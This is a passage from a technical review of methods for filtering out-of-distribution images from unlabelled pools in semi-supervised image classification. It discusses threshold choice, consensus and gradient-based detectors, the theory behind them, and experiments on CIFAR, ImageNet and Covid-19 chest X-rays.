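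A stricter cut raises purity but loses in-class images, and that loss can hurt accuracy more than the added purity helps. Park and colleagues tried cuts at one, two, three and four standard deviations on their animal benchmark, and the final classifier's accuracy was 76.32%, 81.08%, 83.50% and 81.00%. Loosening the cut from two to three standard deviations raised the share of in-class images accepted from 63.61% to 85.55% and lowered the share of outliers rejected from 99.76% to 97.22%. In a pool of 30,000 animals and 20,000 vehicles, that adds about 6,600 animals and 500 vehicles, and it improved accuracy by 2.4 points.

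The best threshold probably depends on the contamination rate. If the same error rates held in a pool with 80% outliers, purity would be about 98% at two standard deviations and 88% at three, so the looser threshold might no longer be better.

### Over-rejection when labels are few

Detectors often reject too much of the pool, and one admitted only 0.29% of its pool. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, trace over-rejection to detectors that learn from the labelled data alone. Such detectors rely on a model being confident about in-class images and unsure about outliers. With five or ten labels per class, the model is unsure about nearly everything, so the detector rejects most of the pool, including the images the classifier needs.

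Their alternative came from an experiment with several FixMatch models that had the same starting weights and the same labels. Each model trained on a different set of 20,000 unlabelled images, half of them outliers. The models mostly agreed about in-class images and often disagreed about outliers. Training on the same labels leads the models to the same answer for a horse, but there are no labels to do this for an outlier such as a truck, so one model may settle on "horse" and another on "frog". Confirmation bias therefore helps to reveal outliers, because it makes the models confident in different wrong answers.

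Training many models is expensive, so Kong and colleagues put ten classifiers, called heads, on one shared encoder. Each head trains on the labels and on its own pseudo-labels. An extra loss term penalises statistical dependence between the predictions of any two heads, and this pushes them apart. Both losses update only the heads, since forced disagreement could damage the encoder. The consensus score of an image is the average over all pairs of heads of

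$$\exp\big(-\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert\big)$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the class probabilities from the two heads and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If two heads both give 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "frog", the pair contributes 1. If one of them reverses those numbers, the distance is 1.6 and the pair contributes 0.20.

The scores are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the pool and averaged over training. Otsu's method sets the threshold $\tau_{\text{open}}$, but images below it stay in the loss with a reduced weight of $(s/\tau_{\text{open}})^{1.5}$, where $s$ is the image's score. With a threshold of 0.6, an image that scores 0.3 has a weight of about 0.35. A misplaced threshold therefore does less damage than if the filter removed images outright. A further loss term trains the encoder to move images with low consensus away from the known classes.

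Kong and colleagues tested many methods with the same network and data splits, averaging three runs. In the table, the known classes in CIFAR-10 are its six animal classes, and CIFAR-100 is split into 50 known and 50 unknown classes.

| Accuracy on known classes (%) | CIFAR-10, 5 labels per class | CIFAR-100, 5 labels | CIFAR-100, 10 labels | CIFAR-100, 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 26.8 | 23.5 | 35.2 | 45.1 |
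| FixMatch | 85.6 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| SimMatch | 85.1 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 69.8 |
| MixMatch | 34.7 | 30.3 | 36.3 | 52.8 |
| Filter of Yu and colleagues | 42.3 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 56.9 |
| OpenMatch | 47.3 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 68.0 |
| IOMatch | 90.1 | 56.5 | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| Kong and colleagues | 89.7 | 57.0 | 65.4 | 71.1 |

FixMatch, SimMatch and MixMatch do not try to handle outliers, but the last four methods do. OpenMatch, which adds an in-or-out classifier for each known class to FixMatch, is the clearest case of a filter doing harm, scoring 38 points below plain FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The filter of Yu and colleagues also fell far below FixMatch, but it is a less fair example because it is built on MixMatch, which it beat in all four settings.

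With ten labels per class on CIFAR-100, the ten heads beat FixMatch by 5.6 points but beat SimMatch, the best method that ignores outliers, by only 1.6. IOMatch, another method designed to avoid over-rejection, came within 1.3 points of them in every column and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. Kong and colleagues report each method's best accuracy over all training epochs, and picking that epoch requires a labelled test set.

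The threshold accounts for only part of the improvement, and the largest gain in both experiments came from changing the representation. On CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, adding the heads with their disagreement penalty raised FixMatch's accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3%. Changing the representation by training the encoder on the consensus scores raised it to 64.2%, and reducing the weights of suspected outliers raised it to 65.4%. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 1% of the images labelled, the corresponding figures were 72.7%, 75.3%, 82.3% and 84.4%.

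Kong and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Semi-iNat-2021, which has 9,721 labelled images in 810 categories and 313,248 unlabelled images, including many from unknown classes. Starting from an encoder pretrained without labels, the labels-only model scored 16.15%, FixMatch 20.80%, SimMatch 22.18% and the ten-head method (here with six heads) 22.87%. The three other methods that handle outliers scored between 16.94% and 21.84%, all below SimMatch.

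The method may be least suited to problems with few classes. The penalty pushes the heads apart on in-class images as well as outliers, and Kong and colleagues warn that this can destabilise training when there are as few classes as in CIFAR-10. When they counted all the unknown classes as one extra class and averaged the recall over every class, their method scored 71.5% on CIFAR-10 with ten labels per class, compared with 75.1% for IOMatch.

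### What no filter can promise

Labelled data can guarantee a limit on the share of in-class images that a filter rejects, as in the example with 20 held-back images. There is no such guarantee for the share of outliers it accepts, because labelled images don't show where outliers lie. Some new class could fall inside any region of the feature space that the filter accepts.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied this problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if some method, given enough training examples, gets close to the lowest possible error with high probability. They found a condition that every learnable detection problem must meet, and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. They also point out that some of the conditions behind these impossibility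 theorems may not hold in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Uniform learnability means, roughly, that the same number of examples is enough for every problem of a given type, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. The paper also gives algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable.

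A simple case shows how the two can differ. Suppose the in-class images fill a region of unknown shape and every outlier lies more than a distance $\delta$ outside it. A filter that accepts everything within $\delta$ of a labelled image keeps out every outlier, and it accepts nearly all in-class images once the labelled ones are dense enough. A smaller $\delta$ requires more labelled images. Some number is enough for each $\delta$, but no single number is enough for every $\delta$. In practice $\delta$ is unknown, so someone with 24 labels could not tell whether 24 are enough.

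An unlabelled pool helps because it contains some of the outliers, but it isn't enough on its own for a guarantee about them either. Suppose 70% of a pool looks just like the labelled images and 30% looks odd. The contamination rate could be 30%, with every outlier looking odd, or 50%, with 40% of the outliers indistinguishable from in-class images. Both produce the same pool, however large it is. Any guarantee about outliers therefore needs an assumption about how different they are from in-class images.

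### The SAL theorem

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) make such an assumption in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* and derive bounds on both kinds of error. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), picks likely outliers from the pool and then trains a detector to tell them from the labelled images.

SAL first trains a classifier on the labelled data. For each pool image it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, using the predicted class as the label, and subtracts the average gradient of the labelled images. Call the result $g_i$. The top singular vector $v$ is the direction along which these gradients vary most, and the score is the squared length of $g_i$ along it:

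$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_i (u\cdot g_i)^2, \qquad s_i = (g_i\cdot v)^2$$

Images that score above a threshold $T$ become candidate outliers. Du and colleagues suggest setting $T$ so that about 95% of the labelled images score below it.

For the last layer, this is the same gradient that moved the weights in the earlier example of a truck with the pseudo-label "horse". For class $k$ it equals $(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=\hat y])\,z$, the prediction error times the feature vector, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Suppose $z\cdot z = 10$. If the classifier gives a deer probabilities of 0.98 for "deer" and 0.02 for "horse", the squared length of the gradient is $(0.02^2+0.02^2)\times 10 = 0.008$. If it gives a truck 0.60 for "horse" and 0.40 for "deer", the squared length is 3.2, 400 times as much. But if it gives the truck 0.96 for "horse" and 0.04 for "deer", the squared length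 is only 0.032.

This is a weakness when removing outliers from an unlabelled pool, because FixMatch uses only unlabelled images with a confidence of at least 0.95, and outliers with that much confidence have small gradients unless their feature vectors are long. Du and colleagues compute gradients for the penultimate layer instead of the last one, but the prediction error is a factor in those gradients too.

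The direction $v$ also has to point towards the outliers, which it may not do if they are rare. Suppose 100 in-class gradients each lie 0.5 from the origin along one axis, and each outlier lies 3 from it along a perpendicular axis. The in-class gradients contribute 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the sum that $v$ maximises. Two outliers contribute 18, so $v$ follows the in-class axis and both outliers score 0. With a third outlier, their contribution rises to 27, $v$ switches to their axis, and all three score 9.

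The theorem therefore assumes a gap, $\zeta$. For every classifier that does well on the in-class data, the average gradient over the pool must differ from the average over in-class data by more than $\zeta$. The theorem also requires a smooth loss, with a constant $\beta$ that limits how fast the gradient can change, and large numbers of labelled images ($n$) and pool images ($m$) compared with the number of weights $d$. Let $R^*$ be the lowest achievable loss on in-class data and $M'$ an upper limit on the score. Then, with probability at least 0.9, the share of in-class images wrongly rejected satisfies

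$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{8\beta R^*}{T} + O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac dn}\right) + O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\right)$$

and the share of outliers wrongly accepted satisfies

$$\text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \frac{\max\{0,\,1-\Delta/\pi\}}{1-T/M'} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi^2 n}}\right) + \text{(a similar term in } m)$$

where $\Delta = 0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta R^*$ and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 for which $(1-\eta)^2\zeta^2 > 8\beta R^*$.

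The bound on in-class errors comes from Markov's inequality. If the in-class scores average 0.01, at most 5% of them can exceed 0.2. A classifier that fits the in-class data well has small gradients there, so the average score is low.

For the outliers, a second theorem gives a condition under which the main error term is zero:

$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$$

This condition is harder to meet when outliers are rare. The pool's average gradient differs from the in-class average by $\pi$ times the difference between the outlier and in-class averages. With $R^* = 0$, the outlier and in-class averages must differ by at least $1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 1.4 at a contamination rate of 50%, 3.2 at 10% and 10.1 at 1%.

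The bound on outlier errors looks too strong as printed. $M'$ is an upper limit computed from bounds on the weights and the loss, and it can be far above any score that occurs. Suppose $M'$ is 1,000, the contamination rate is 10% and every outlier scores about 10, which is enough to meet the condition. The theorem covers any $T$ below 900 and implies that almost no outlier scores below $T$, but with $T = 500$ every outlier does. The proof divides the scores by $M'$ before applying Markov's inequality, but does not divide their average by $M'$.

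The terms containing $d$ are also large in practice. Du and colleagues used a network with about two million weights and 25,000 labelled images, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is around 9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound this large is uninformative. With tens of labels, the term would be far larger. The theorem helps to explain why the method can work, but it gives no guarantee for any particular filter.

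### SAL's results and pool filtering

SAL did much better in tests than the theorem guarantees. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-100 with 250 labels per class and pools in which 10% of the images were outliers. They compared SAL with WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, at detecting new outliers from the same source as those in the pool. Averaged over five sources, FPR95 was 1.88% for SAL and 7.80% for WOODS. Most of that gap comes from photographs of places, where SAL reached 3.53% and WOODS 29.58%. On house numbers and two sets of scene pictures, both methods were below 0.2%.

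Near outliers were harder to detect. With 50 of CIFAR-100's classes as the known classes and the other 50 as outliers, FPR95 was 29.71% for SAL and 41.28% for WOODS. Outliers from a source missing from the pool were also harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, SAL's FPR95 on photographs of places was 14.76% when the pool contained random web images, compared with 2.57% when it contained photographs of places.

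All these results concern outlier detection, so they do not show whether filtering improves pseudo-labels. SAL's classifier learns only from the labelled images, not from the in-class images in the pool. It reached 73.71% accuracy on the 100 known classes, against 75.22% for WOODS and 75.96% for an ordinary classifier with twice as many labels. Du and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having half the labels, but WOODS was more accurate with the same 25,000 labels.

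For pool cleaning, the error rates of SAL's filtering step are more relevant than the FPR95 of the finished detector. With textures as the outliers and a contamination rate of 10%, that step wrongly rejected 3.7% of in-class images and wrongly accepted 30% of outliers. The share of outliers accepted was 37% at 5% contamination, 20% at 50%, and 26% at 90%. At 10% contamination, about a third of the "outliers" that the detector trains on are in-class images. The detector still reached an FPR95 of 5.73% on textures, so it tolerates many wrong labels. Training the detector matters a great deal, since the gradient score alone had an average FPR95 of 33.58% over the five sources.

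To get a cleaner pool, one could therefore run the trained detector over it again instead of relying on the first split. In a pool of 50,000 with 80% textures, the first split would accept about 9,500 in-class images and 10,000 outliers, going by the error rates at 70% and 90%. The trained detector would accept about the same number of in-class images but only about 2,300 outliers, which raises the in-class share of accepted images from 49% to 80%.

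## Two filtering systems from start to finish

Filtering the unlabelled pool is only worthwhile if it improves the classifier trained afterwards. Park and colleagues' OpenCoS filters a pool of photographs, then trains on both the accepted and the rejected images, in different ways. A group working on Covid-19 filtered a pool of chest X-rays and discarded the rejected images. Both groups measured the accuracy of the final classifier, so their experiments test the whole process and not only the detector.

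### How OpenCoS uses both parts of the pool

Park and colleagues pretrain a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on every image, then split the pool with their cosine score and two-standard-deviation rule.

The accepted images go into an ordinary semi-supervised method. Most of the CIFAR experiments use ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch that also adjusts its guessed labels towards the expected class proportions, and the ImageNet experiments use FixMatch. Before this training begins, Park and colleagues train a linear classifier on the frozen features, using the few true labels. They give hard labels to the accepted images it classifies most confidently, and these are then treated as true labels. They take the top 10% of the accepted images when there are four labels per class, and the top 1% when there are 25. For example, if the filter accepts 7,000 images on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, the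 training set gains 700 guessed labels on top of the 40 true ones.

Each rejected image $u$ gets a soft label, which spreads its probability over the known classes:

$$q_c(u) = \frac{\exp(s_c(u)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k(u)/T)}$$

Here $s_c(u)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the prototype of class $c$, and $T$ is the temperature, set to 0.1. Suppose a picture of a gazelle has similarity 0.6 to the deer prototype, 0.4 to the horse prototype and 0.3 to the other four animals. Its soft label is 75% deer, 10% horse and about 4% for each of the others. A picture of a truck with similarity 0.1 to all six prototypes gets one sixth for each class.

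The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} + \lambda\, H\big(q(u),\, p(u)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}$ is the loss of the semi-supervised method on the labelled and accepted images, $p(u)$ holds the classifier's probabilities for the rejected image, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The soft label gives the truck animal labels, but it still corrects the classifier in a way that pseudo-label training does not. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, where $p_k$ is the classifier's probability and $q_k$ is the soft label's. If the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.96 and the soft label gives it 0.17, the gradient is 0.96 − 0.17 = 0.79, and the training step lowers the horse score. The soft labels also come from the pretrained representation, so the classifier's mistakes do not affect them.

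Rejected images pass through their own batch-normalisation layers, so they do not distort the statistics that the network uses for the accepted images.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the soft labels carry any information about the known classes. They trained a new network from random weights using only out-of-class images and their soft labels. Trained on vehicle images, it classified the six animal classes with 39.76% accuracy, where guessing would give about 17%. Trained on house numbers, it reached 25.97% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing. House numbers contain no animals or vehicles, so anything the network learned about those classes came from the soft labels.

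### What each part adds

For the ablation, Park and colleagues mixed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40,000 pictures of house numbers and gave the system four labels per class. They added the system's parts one at a time and averaged the results of three runs on the same 40 labelled images.

| Parts in use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ReMixMatch on the whole pool | 22.53 |
| Filter added | 50.87 |
| Soft labels for rejected images added | 55.25 |
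| Separate batch normalisation added | 56.70 |
| Hard labels for the most confident images added | 58.02 |

The filter accounts for 28 of the 35 points gained. Soft labels add another 4.4. The last two parts add about 1.4 points each, and since the standard deviations are around one point, either gain could be due to chance.

A linear classifier trained on the same kind of SimCLR features with labels alone, ignoring the pool after pretraining, scored 56.89%. In the ablation, the filter on its own did worse than this, and the complete system did about one point better. The comparison is rough because the linear classifier's score is an average over three draws of 40 labels. The complete system averaged 66.42% over such draws, so the ablation probably used an unlucky draw, on which the linear classifier might also have done worse.

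The 22.53% is a poor measure of the damage done by outliers, because ReMixMatch also failed without them. When Park and colleagues pretrained and trained on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images alone, ReMixMatch reached only about 28%, and the linear classifier 55.27%. A perfect filter would leave this clean pool, yet the actual filter led to 50.87%, far above ReMixMatch's clean-pool result. The encoders and the labelled images differed, which may explain some of the gap. But the filter also rejects many CIFAR-10 images that lie far from every prototype, which are the ones ReMixMatch is most likely to mislabel. If this explanation is right, much of the filter's benefit comes from selecting easy images, which would help even in a pool with no outliers.

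It is also unclear how much the class information in the soft labels matters. Park and colleagues varied $T$ and $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 4 on CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet outliers, and accuracy with four labels per class stayed between 35.9% and 38.4% in every combination. At $T = 4$ the gazelle's soft label would be only 18% deer, almost the same as the truck's. The benefit may therefore come mainly from training the network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers.

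### OpenCoS against a labels-only baseline

The main experiments use pools of 50,000 images. Outliers make up 80% of each pool in all but one test. In that test, the known classes are animals and the outliers are vehicles, which make up 40% of the pool. The table gives accuracy with four labels per class, averaged over three draws of labels. All methods start from SimCLR weights pretrained on the same pool.

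| Accuracy (%) | Animals, with vehicles | CIFAR-10, with house numbers | CIFAR-10, with Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, with house numbers | CIFAR-100, with Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, linear classifier | 65.58 | 56.89 | 58.20 | 22.86 | 27.93 |
| Labels only, whole network | 67.29 | 42.16 | 54.26 | 18.99 | 29.57 |
| FixMatch | 34.94 | 32.70 | 35.99 | 23.56 | 30.70 |
| ReMixMatch | 47.61 | 24.56 | 28.51 | 9.36 | 22.33 |
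| OpenMatch | 52.09 | 55.93 | 62.71 | 14.85 | 17.82 |
| OpenCoS with FixMatch | 73.09 | 50.23 | 55.12 | 23.57 | 30.66 |
| OpenCoS with ReMixMatch | 81.29 | 66.42 | 69.38 | 30.29 | 36.79 |

On CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet outliers, OpenCoS raised ReMixMatch's accuracy from 28.51% to 69.38%. The linear classifier had already reached 58.20%, so the useful gain is 11 points, not 41. Over the five pools, OpenCoS with ReMixMatch beat the better of the two labels-only models by 7 to 14 points, and by 4 to 10 points with 25 labels per class. Few filtering methods have been shown to improve on this baseline.

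OpenCoS's results depend on the method it is built on. When Park and colleagues built it on FixMatch, it scored below the linear classifier on both CIFAR-10 pools and made no difference to FixMatch's score on CIFAR-100.

The comparison may also understate how well the unfiltered methods can do. Park and colleagues report the median of the last five checkpoints out of 50, and FixMatch got much worse during training. On the animal classes, its best checkpoint averaged 75.83%, against 34.94% at the end. OpenCoS's accuracy barely changed, with a best checkpoint of 81.77%. Kong and colleagues later got 85.6% with unfiltered FixMatch on the same six classes with five labels each, which is higher than OpenCoS's result here with four. They reported the best epoch and used a different network and training set-up, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a well-tuned FixMatch with a good stopping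 rule might match OpenCoS on this task.

OpenCoS's lead over ReMixMatch also depended on the size of the network. On a smaller Wide-ResNet, in a single run on CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet outliers and 25 labels per class, OpenCoS scored 47.15% and ReMixMatch 45.21%. On the ResNet-50, they scored 55.74% and 48.42% in the same setting. SimCLR pretraining did little for the smaller network, and OpenCoS relies on that pretraining for both its filter and its starting weights.

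### Smaller gains on ImageNet

Park and colleagues then took nine groups of related ImageNet classes, such as 118 kinds of dog or 11 kinds of scenery, and treated each group as a separate task. The unlabelled pool was all of ImageNet, so between 88% and 98.9% of it was out-of-class. Each class had 25 labelled images.

Even without a filter, FixMatch beat the better labels-only model on seven of the nine tasks. OpenCoS beat FixMatch on all nine. Its margin was 0.9 points for dogs, 5.6 for food and a little over 3 on average. For birds, the scores were 77.37% with labels only, 78.73% for FixMatch and 81.68% for OpenCoS. When OpenCoS was built on ReMixMatch instead, the gains were at most 1.4 points. So ReMixMatch was the better base on CIFAR and FixMatch on ImageNet, and someone without a labelled test set would not know which to choose.

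In the ImageNet experiments, OpenCoS kept the rejected images in the FixMatch loss. Park and colleagues found that this worked better than removing them, possibly because removal left too little training data. The improvement therefore comes from the extra hard and soft labels rather than from excluding outliers.

With a small vision transformer pretrained by DINO in place of the SimCLR network, OpenCoS still improved on FixMatch in every task, by 1.5 to 5.1 points. But changing the encoder raised FixMatch's own score by 4 to 15 points, nearly 11 on average. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more by looking for a better encoder than by building a filter.

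*Coreset Sampling from Open-Set for Fine-Grained Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes SimCore, a method that selects part of a large, open unlabelled collection and uses that part only to pretrain the encoder. When the collection consisted of web images, plain fine-tuning of this encoder on the labelled images beat open-set semi-supervised methods that trained on the whole collection.

### Filtering chest X-rays

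The experiment in *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* is much smaller. The task is to tell X-rays of Covid-19 patients from X-rays of healthy people. The positive images come from a public collection of 105, gathered largely from medical journals and websites, and the healthy ones from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labelled set has 20 or 40 images, and the test set has 62, half of them positive.

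The unlabelled pool has 90 images, all from healthy people. In most of the mixtures, 35% or 65% of the images come from a clinic in Costa Rica and the rest come from one of three sources: Indiana, a Chinese collection of children's X-rays, or a collection called ChestX-ray8. The researchers chose the Costa Rican images as the contamination because these had lowered accuracy the most in preliminary tests. For ChestX-ray8, the paper cites a different dataset, CheXpert, and gives Stanford Hospital as the source, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

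The Costa Rican images are out-of-distribution by source, like the car in the snow, but they are not out-of-class. They show healthy chests, and "healthy" is one of the two labelled classes, so in principle a classifier could learn from them.

The researchers pass every image through a network pretrained on ImageNet and give each pool image a "harm coefficient", which is either its Mahalanobis distance from the reference images or its score under the product of histograms. They remove the images with the highest coefficients and train MixMatch on the rest for 50 epochs. For comparison, they also filter by softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout, two scores based on the network's output. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

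The table gives the accuracy of a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, with 40 labels. Each figure is the average of ten runs with different random splits of the data.

| Pool | No filter | Softmax | Dropout | Histograms | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8, 35% Costa Rican | 0.579 | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.717 | 0.811 |
| ChestX-ray8, 65% Costa Rican | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.769 |
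| Chinese, 35% Costa Rican | 0.588 | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Chinese, 65% Costa Rican | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.794 | 0.795 |
| Indiana, 35% Costa Rican | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| Indiana, 65% Costa Rican | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.729 |

Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. For the two ChestX-ray8 mixtures, the text gives Mahalanobis accuracies of 0.78 and 0.79, while the table has 0.811 and 0.769.

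Half of the test images are positive, so a classifier that gives every image the same answer has an accuracy of 0.500. Several of the 0.500 results have a standard deviation of only 0.001 over ten runs, so the classifier must have done this in nearly every run. It probably answered "healthy", since the pool contains only healthy images. Filters based on the network's output did not help, but both distance-based filters raised accuracy, by 14 to 30 points. This difference between distance-based and confidence-based filters is the clearest finding of the study.

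### Why the filtered pool still lost to no pool

The Densenet trained on the 40 labels alone reached 0.851, and no Densenet that also used a filtered pool matched it. Training on the labels alone was also better with AlexNet and with 20 labels. The smallest gap was for a Densenet with 20 labels, which reached 0.798 with a filtered pool and 0.803 without one.

The Costa Rican images can't be the only problem, because clean pools of healthy patients also scored below the labels-only baseline. With 40 labels, the Densenet scored 0.825 with uncontaminated ChestX-ray8 images and 0.735 with Chinese ones. Only an Indiana pool that also contained Covid-19 patients beat the baseline, scoring 0.891. A pool with just one of the two classes seems to hurt performance wherever it comes from. No distance score based on single images can fix this, because each healthy X-ray looks in-distribution on its own.

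The Chinese mixtures suggest the same thing. After filtering with the Mahalanobis distance, their accuracy was 0.812 and 0.795, well above the 0.735 of the clean Chinese pool. A perfect filter would have left only Chinese images, about 58 in one case and 32 in the other, while the clean pool had 90. Accuracy was most likely higher because a smaller harmful pool does less harm. Part of the improvement in the table may therefore come from shrinking the pool rather than from choosing the right images to remove, but not all of it, because the softmax and dropout filters removed just as many images without any benefit. Removing every Costa Rican image and then some of the others at random would show how large each effect is.

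Three features of the design make the filter look better than it would in practice:

- The researchers removed exactly as many images as there were Costa Rican ones, and they left the problem of choosing a threshold out of the study. A hospital would not know this number.
- The Costa Rican images have a black frame around them. A network pretrained on photographs should detect a frame easily, and a filter that does so has not shown that it can detect subtler differences between scanners or patients. Cropping the frame might have kept the images usable.
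- With 62 test images, one image is worth 1.6 percentage points. At an accuracy of 0.8, the sampling error of a single run is about 5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this, but the runs draw on the same 105 positive images and so are not independent.

The classifier may also have learned something other than the disease. All the positive images come from one collection and all the labelled healthy ones from another, so the classifier could be using any difference between the collections, such as resolution or contrast, to tell them apart. The test set has the same structure, so a classifier that did this would still score well on it.

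### A second test by the same laboratory

No independent group seems to have repeated the X-ray experiment. The closest thing to a replication is *Improving Semi-supervised Deep Learning by using Automatic Thresholding*, which shares an author with the original. It uses the same sources, 20 labels, a pool of 90 images, an AlexNet and a test set of 40 images. It replaces the known contamination rate with an automatic threshold, set either by Otsu's method or by clustering the scores into two groups. The table shows the results with ChestX-ray8 pools and labelled images from Indiana. The labels-only baseline scored 67.2%.

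| Share of Costa Rican images | No filter (%) | Known share removed (%) | Otsu's method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 65.8 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| 40% | 62.0 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 66.2 | 61.3 |
| 80% | 60.3 | 61.2 | 58.5 |

The filter beat the labels-only baseline by about two points at the two lower contamination rates, a difference of less than one test image. At the higher rates it fell below the baseline, even when the researchers removed a share of the pool equal to the true contamination rate. With Indiana images in the pool, removing that share helped in two of the four contaminated mixtures and hurt in the other two.

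These gains are much smaller than in the original study, where the Mahalanobis filter raised the accuracy of an AlexNet with 20 labels from 0.511 to 0.685 on the ChestX-ray8 pool with 65% Costa Rican images. The baselines also differ, with an AlexNet trained on 20 labels alone scoring 0.809 in the original and 0.672 in the follow-up, although the data sources were the same. With so few images, the choice of training settings and test images can evidently change accuracy by more than the filter does.

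The follow-up also has a step meant to detect clean pools, so that the filter leaves them alone. It compares the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of all the distances, $\text{CV}_{\text{all}}$, with those of the groups below and above the threshold. The filter removes the upper group only if

$$1.12 \cdot \text{CV}_{\text{all}} < \text{CV}_{\text{below}} + \text{CV}_{\text{above}}$$

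As printed, this rule works backwards. Suppose half the distances lie around 5 and half around 15, each group with a coefficient of 0.1. The overall coefficient is about 0.51, so the left side is 0.57 and the right side 0.2. The condition fails, so the filter keeps everything even though there are two groups. For a single bell-shaped group with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, split in the middle, the left side is 0.22 and the right side about 0.25, so the condition holds and the filter discards half of a clean pool. The inequality may be a misprint that isn't in the code, but anyone implementing the method should check it.

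The results with Chinese labels are stranger. The healthy labelled images showed children, and the labels-only model scored 65.5%. Adding a pool of only Costa Rican images, which the filter is supposed to remove, raised accuracy to 96.5%. Removing the true share from a pool with 80% Costa Rican images lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 52.5%. The 90 healthy X-rays from another country are unlikely to have taught the network so much about Covid-19. They may have helped it to recognise the collection that the positive images came from, or to tell adults from children.

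### Choosing a source by its distance

Both groups filtered individual images, but a project may also have several unlabelled collections to choose from. *MixMOOD* (Calderon-Ramirez, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2020) proposes ranking these collections before any training, using the distance between each whole collection and the labelled set.

They draw 80 images from each set and pass them through a Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, which gives 512 features per image. For each feature $r$ they build a normalised histogram of its values in the labelled sample, $p_r^L$, and another for the unlabelled sample, $p_r^U$. They compare the two histograms, add up the differences over all the features, and subtract the result of comparing the labelled set with itself. Averaged over $C = 30$ repetitions, the distance is

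$$d(L,U) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\,\sum_{r}\delta\big(p_r^{L},p_r^{U}\big) - \sum_{r}\delta\big(p_r^{L},p_r^{L'}\big)\right|$$

where $L'$ is another sample of the labelled set, and $\delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity between two histograms. If a feature has the histogram (0.5, 0.5, 0) among the labelled images and (0, 0.5, 0.5) in the pool, $\delta$ is 0.5. If the two histograms are identical, it is 0. The subtraction removes the part of the difference that is due to chance in drawing small samples.

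To see whether the distance predicts accuracy, Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues trained MixMatch on half the classes of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They used 60, 100 or 150 labels and ten contaminated pools for each dataset. Each pool contained the dataset's remaining classes, images from another dataset, or random noise. The correlation between the cosine distance and accuracy ranged from −0.79 to −0.95. Two simpler versions, based on the distances between nearest images, correlated with accuracy nearly as strongly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only at −0.20 to −0.35 on FashionMNIST.

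The distance also predicted which unlabelled pool would help more, and did so better than intuition. With 60 labelled handwritten digits, a pool of Tiny-ImageNet photographs raised accuracy from the labels-only baseline of 45.7% to 63.7%, while a pool of house numbers raised it only to 48.2%, even though house numbers seem more closely related to the digits. The distance was 15.2 for the photographs and 42.0 for the house numbers. Similarly, for FashionMNIST, a pool of fashion product photographs was further away than Tiny-ImageNet and gave worse results. These accuracies are all somewhat too high because they come from the model that did best on the test data in each run.

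On CIFAR-10, however, the strong correlation comes almost entirely from the four noise pools. Without them, the published averages give correlations of +0.37, −0.05 and +0.17 for 60, 100 and 150 labels. Six pools of real images were all about equally close to the labelled set, and the small differences in distance did not predict which would work best. People can avoid training on random noise without a distance measure. On the other two datasets the correlation remains strong without the noise pools, at −0.96 for MNIST and −0.82 for FashionMNIST with 60 labels, mostly because each had one pool that was both distant and harmful.

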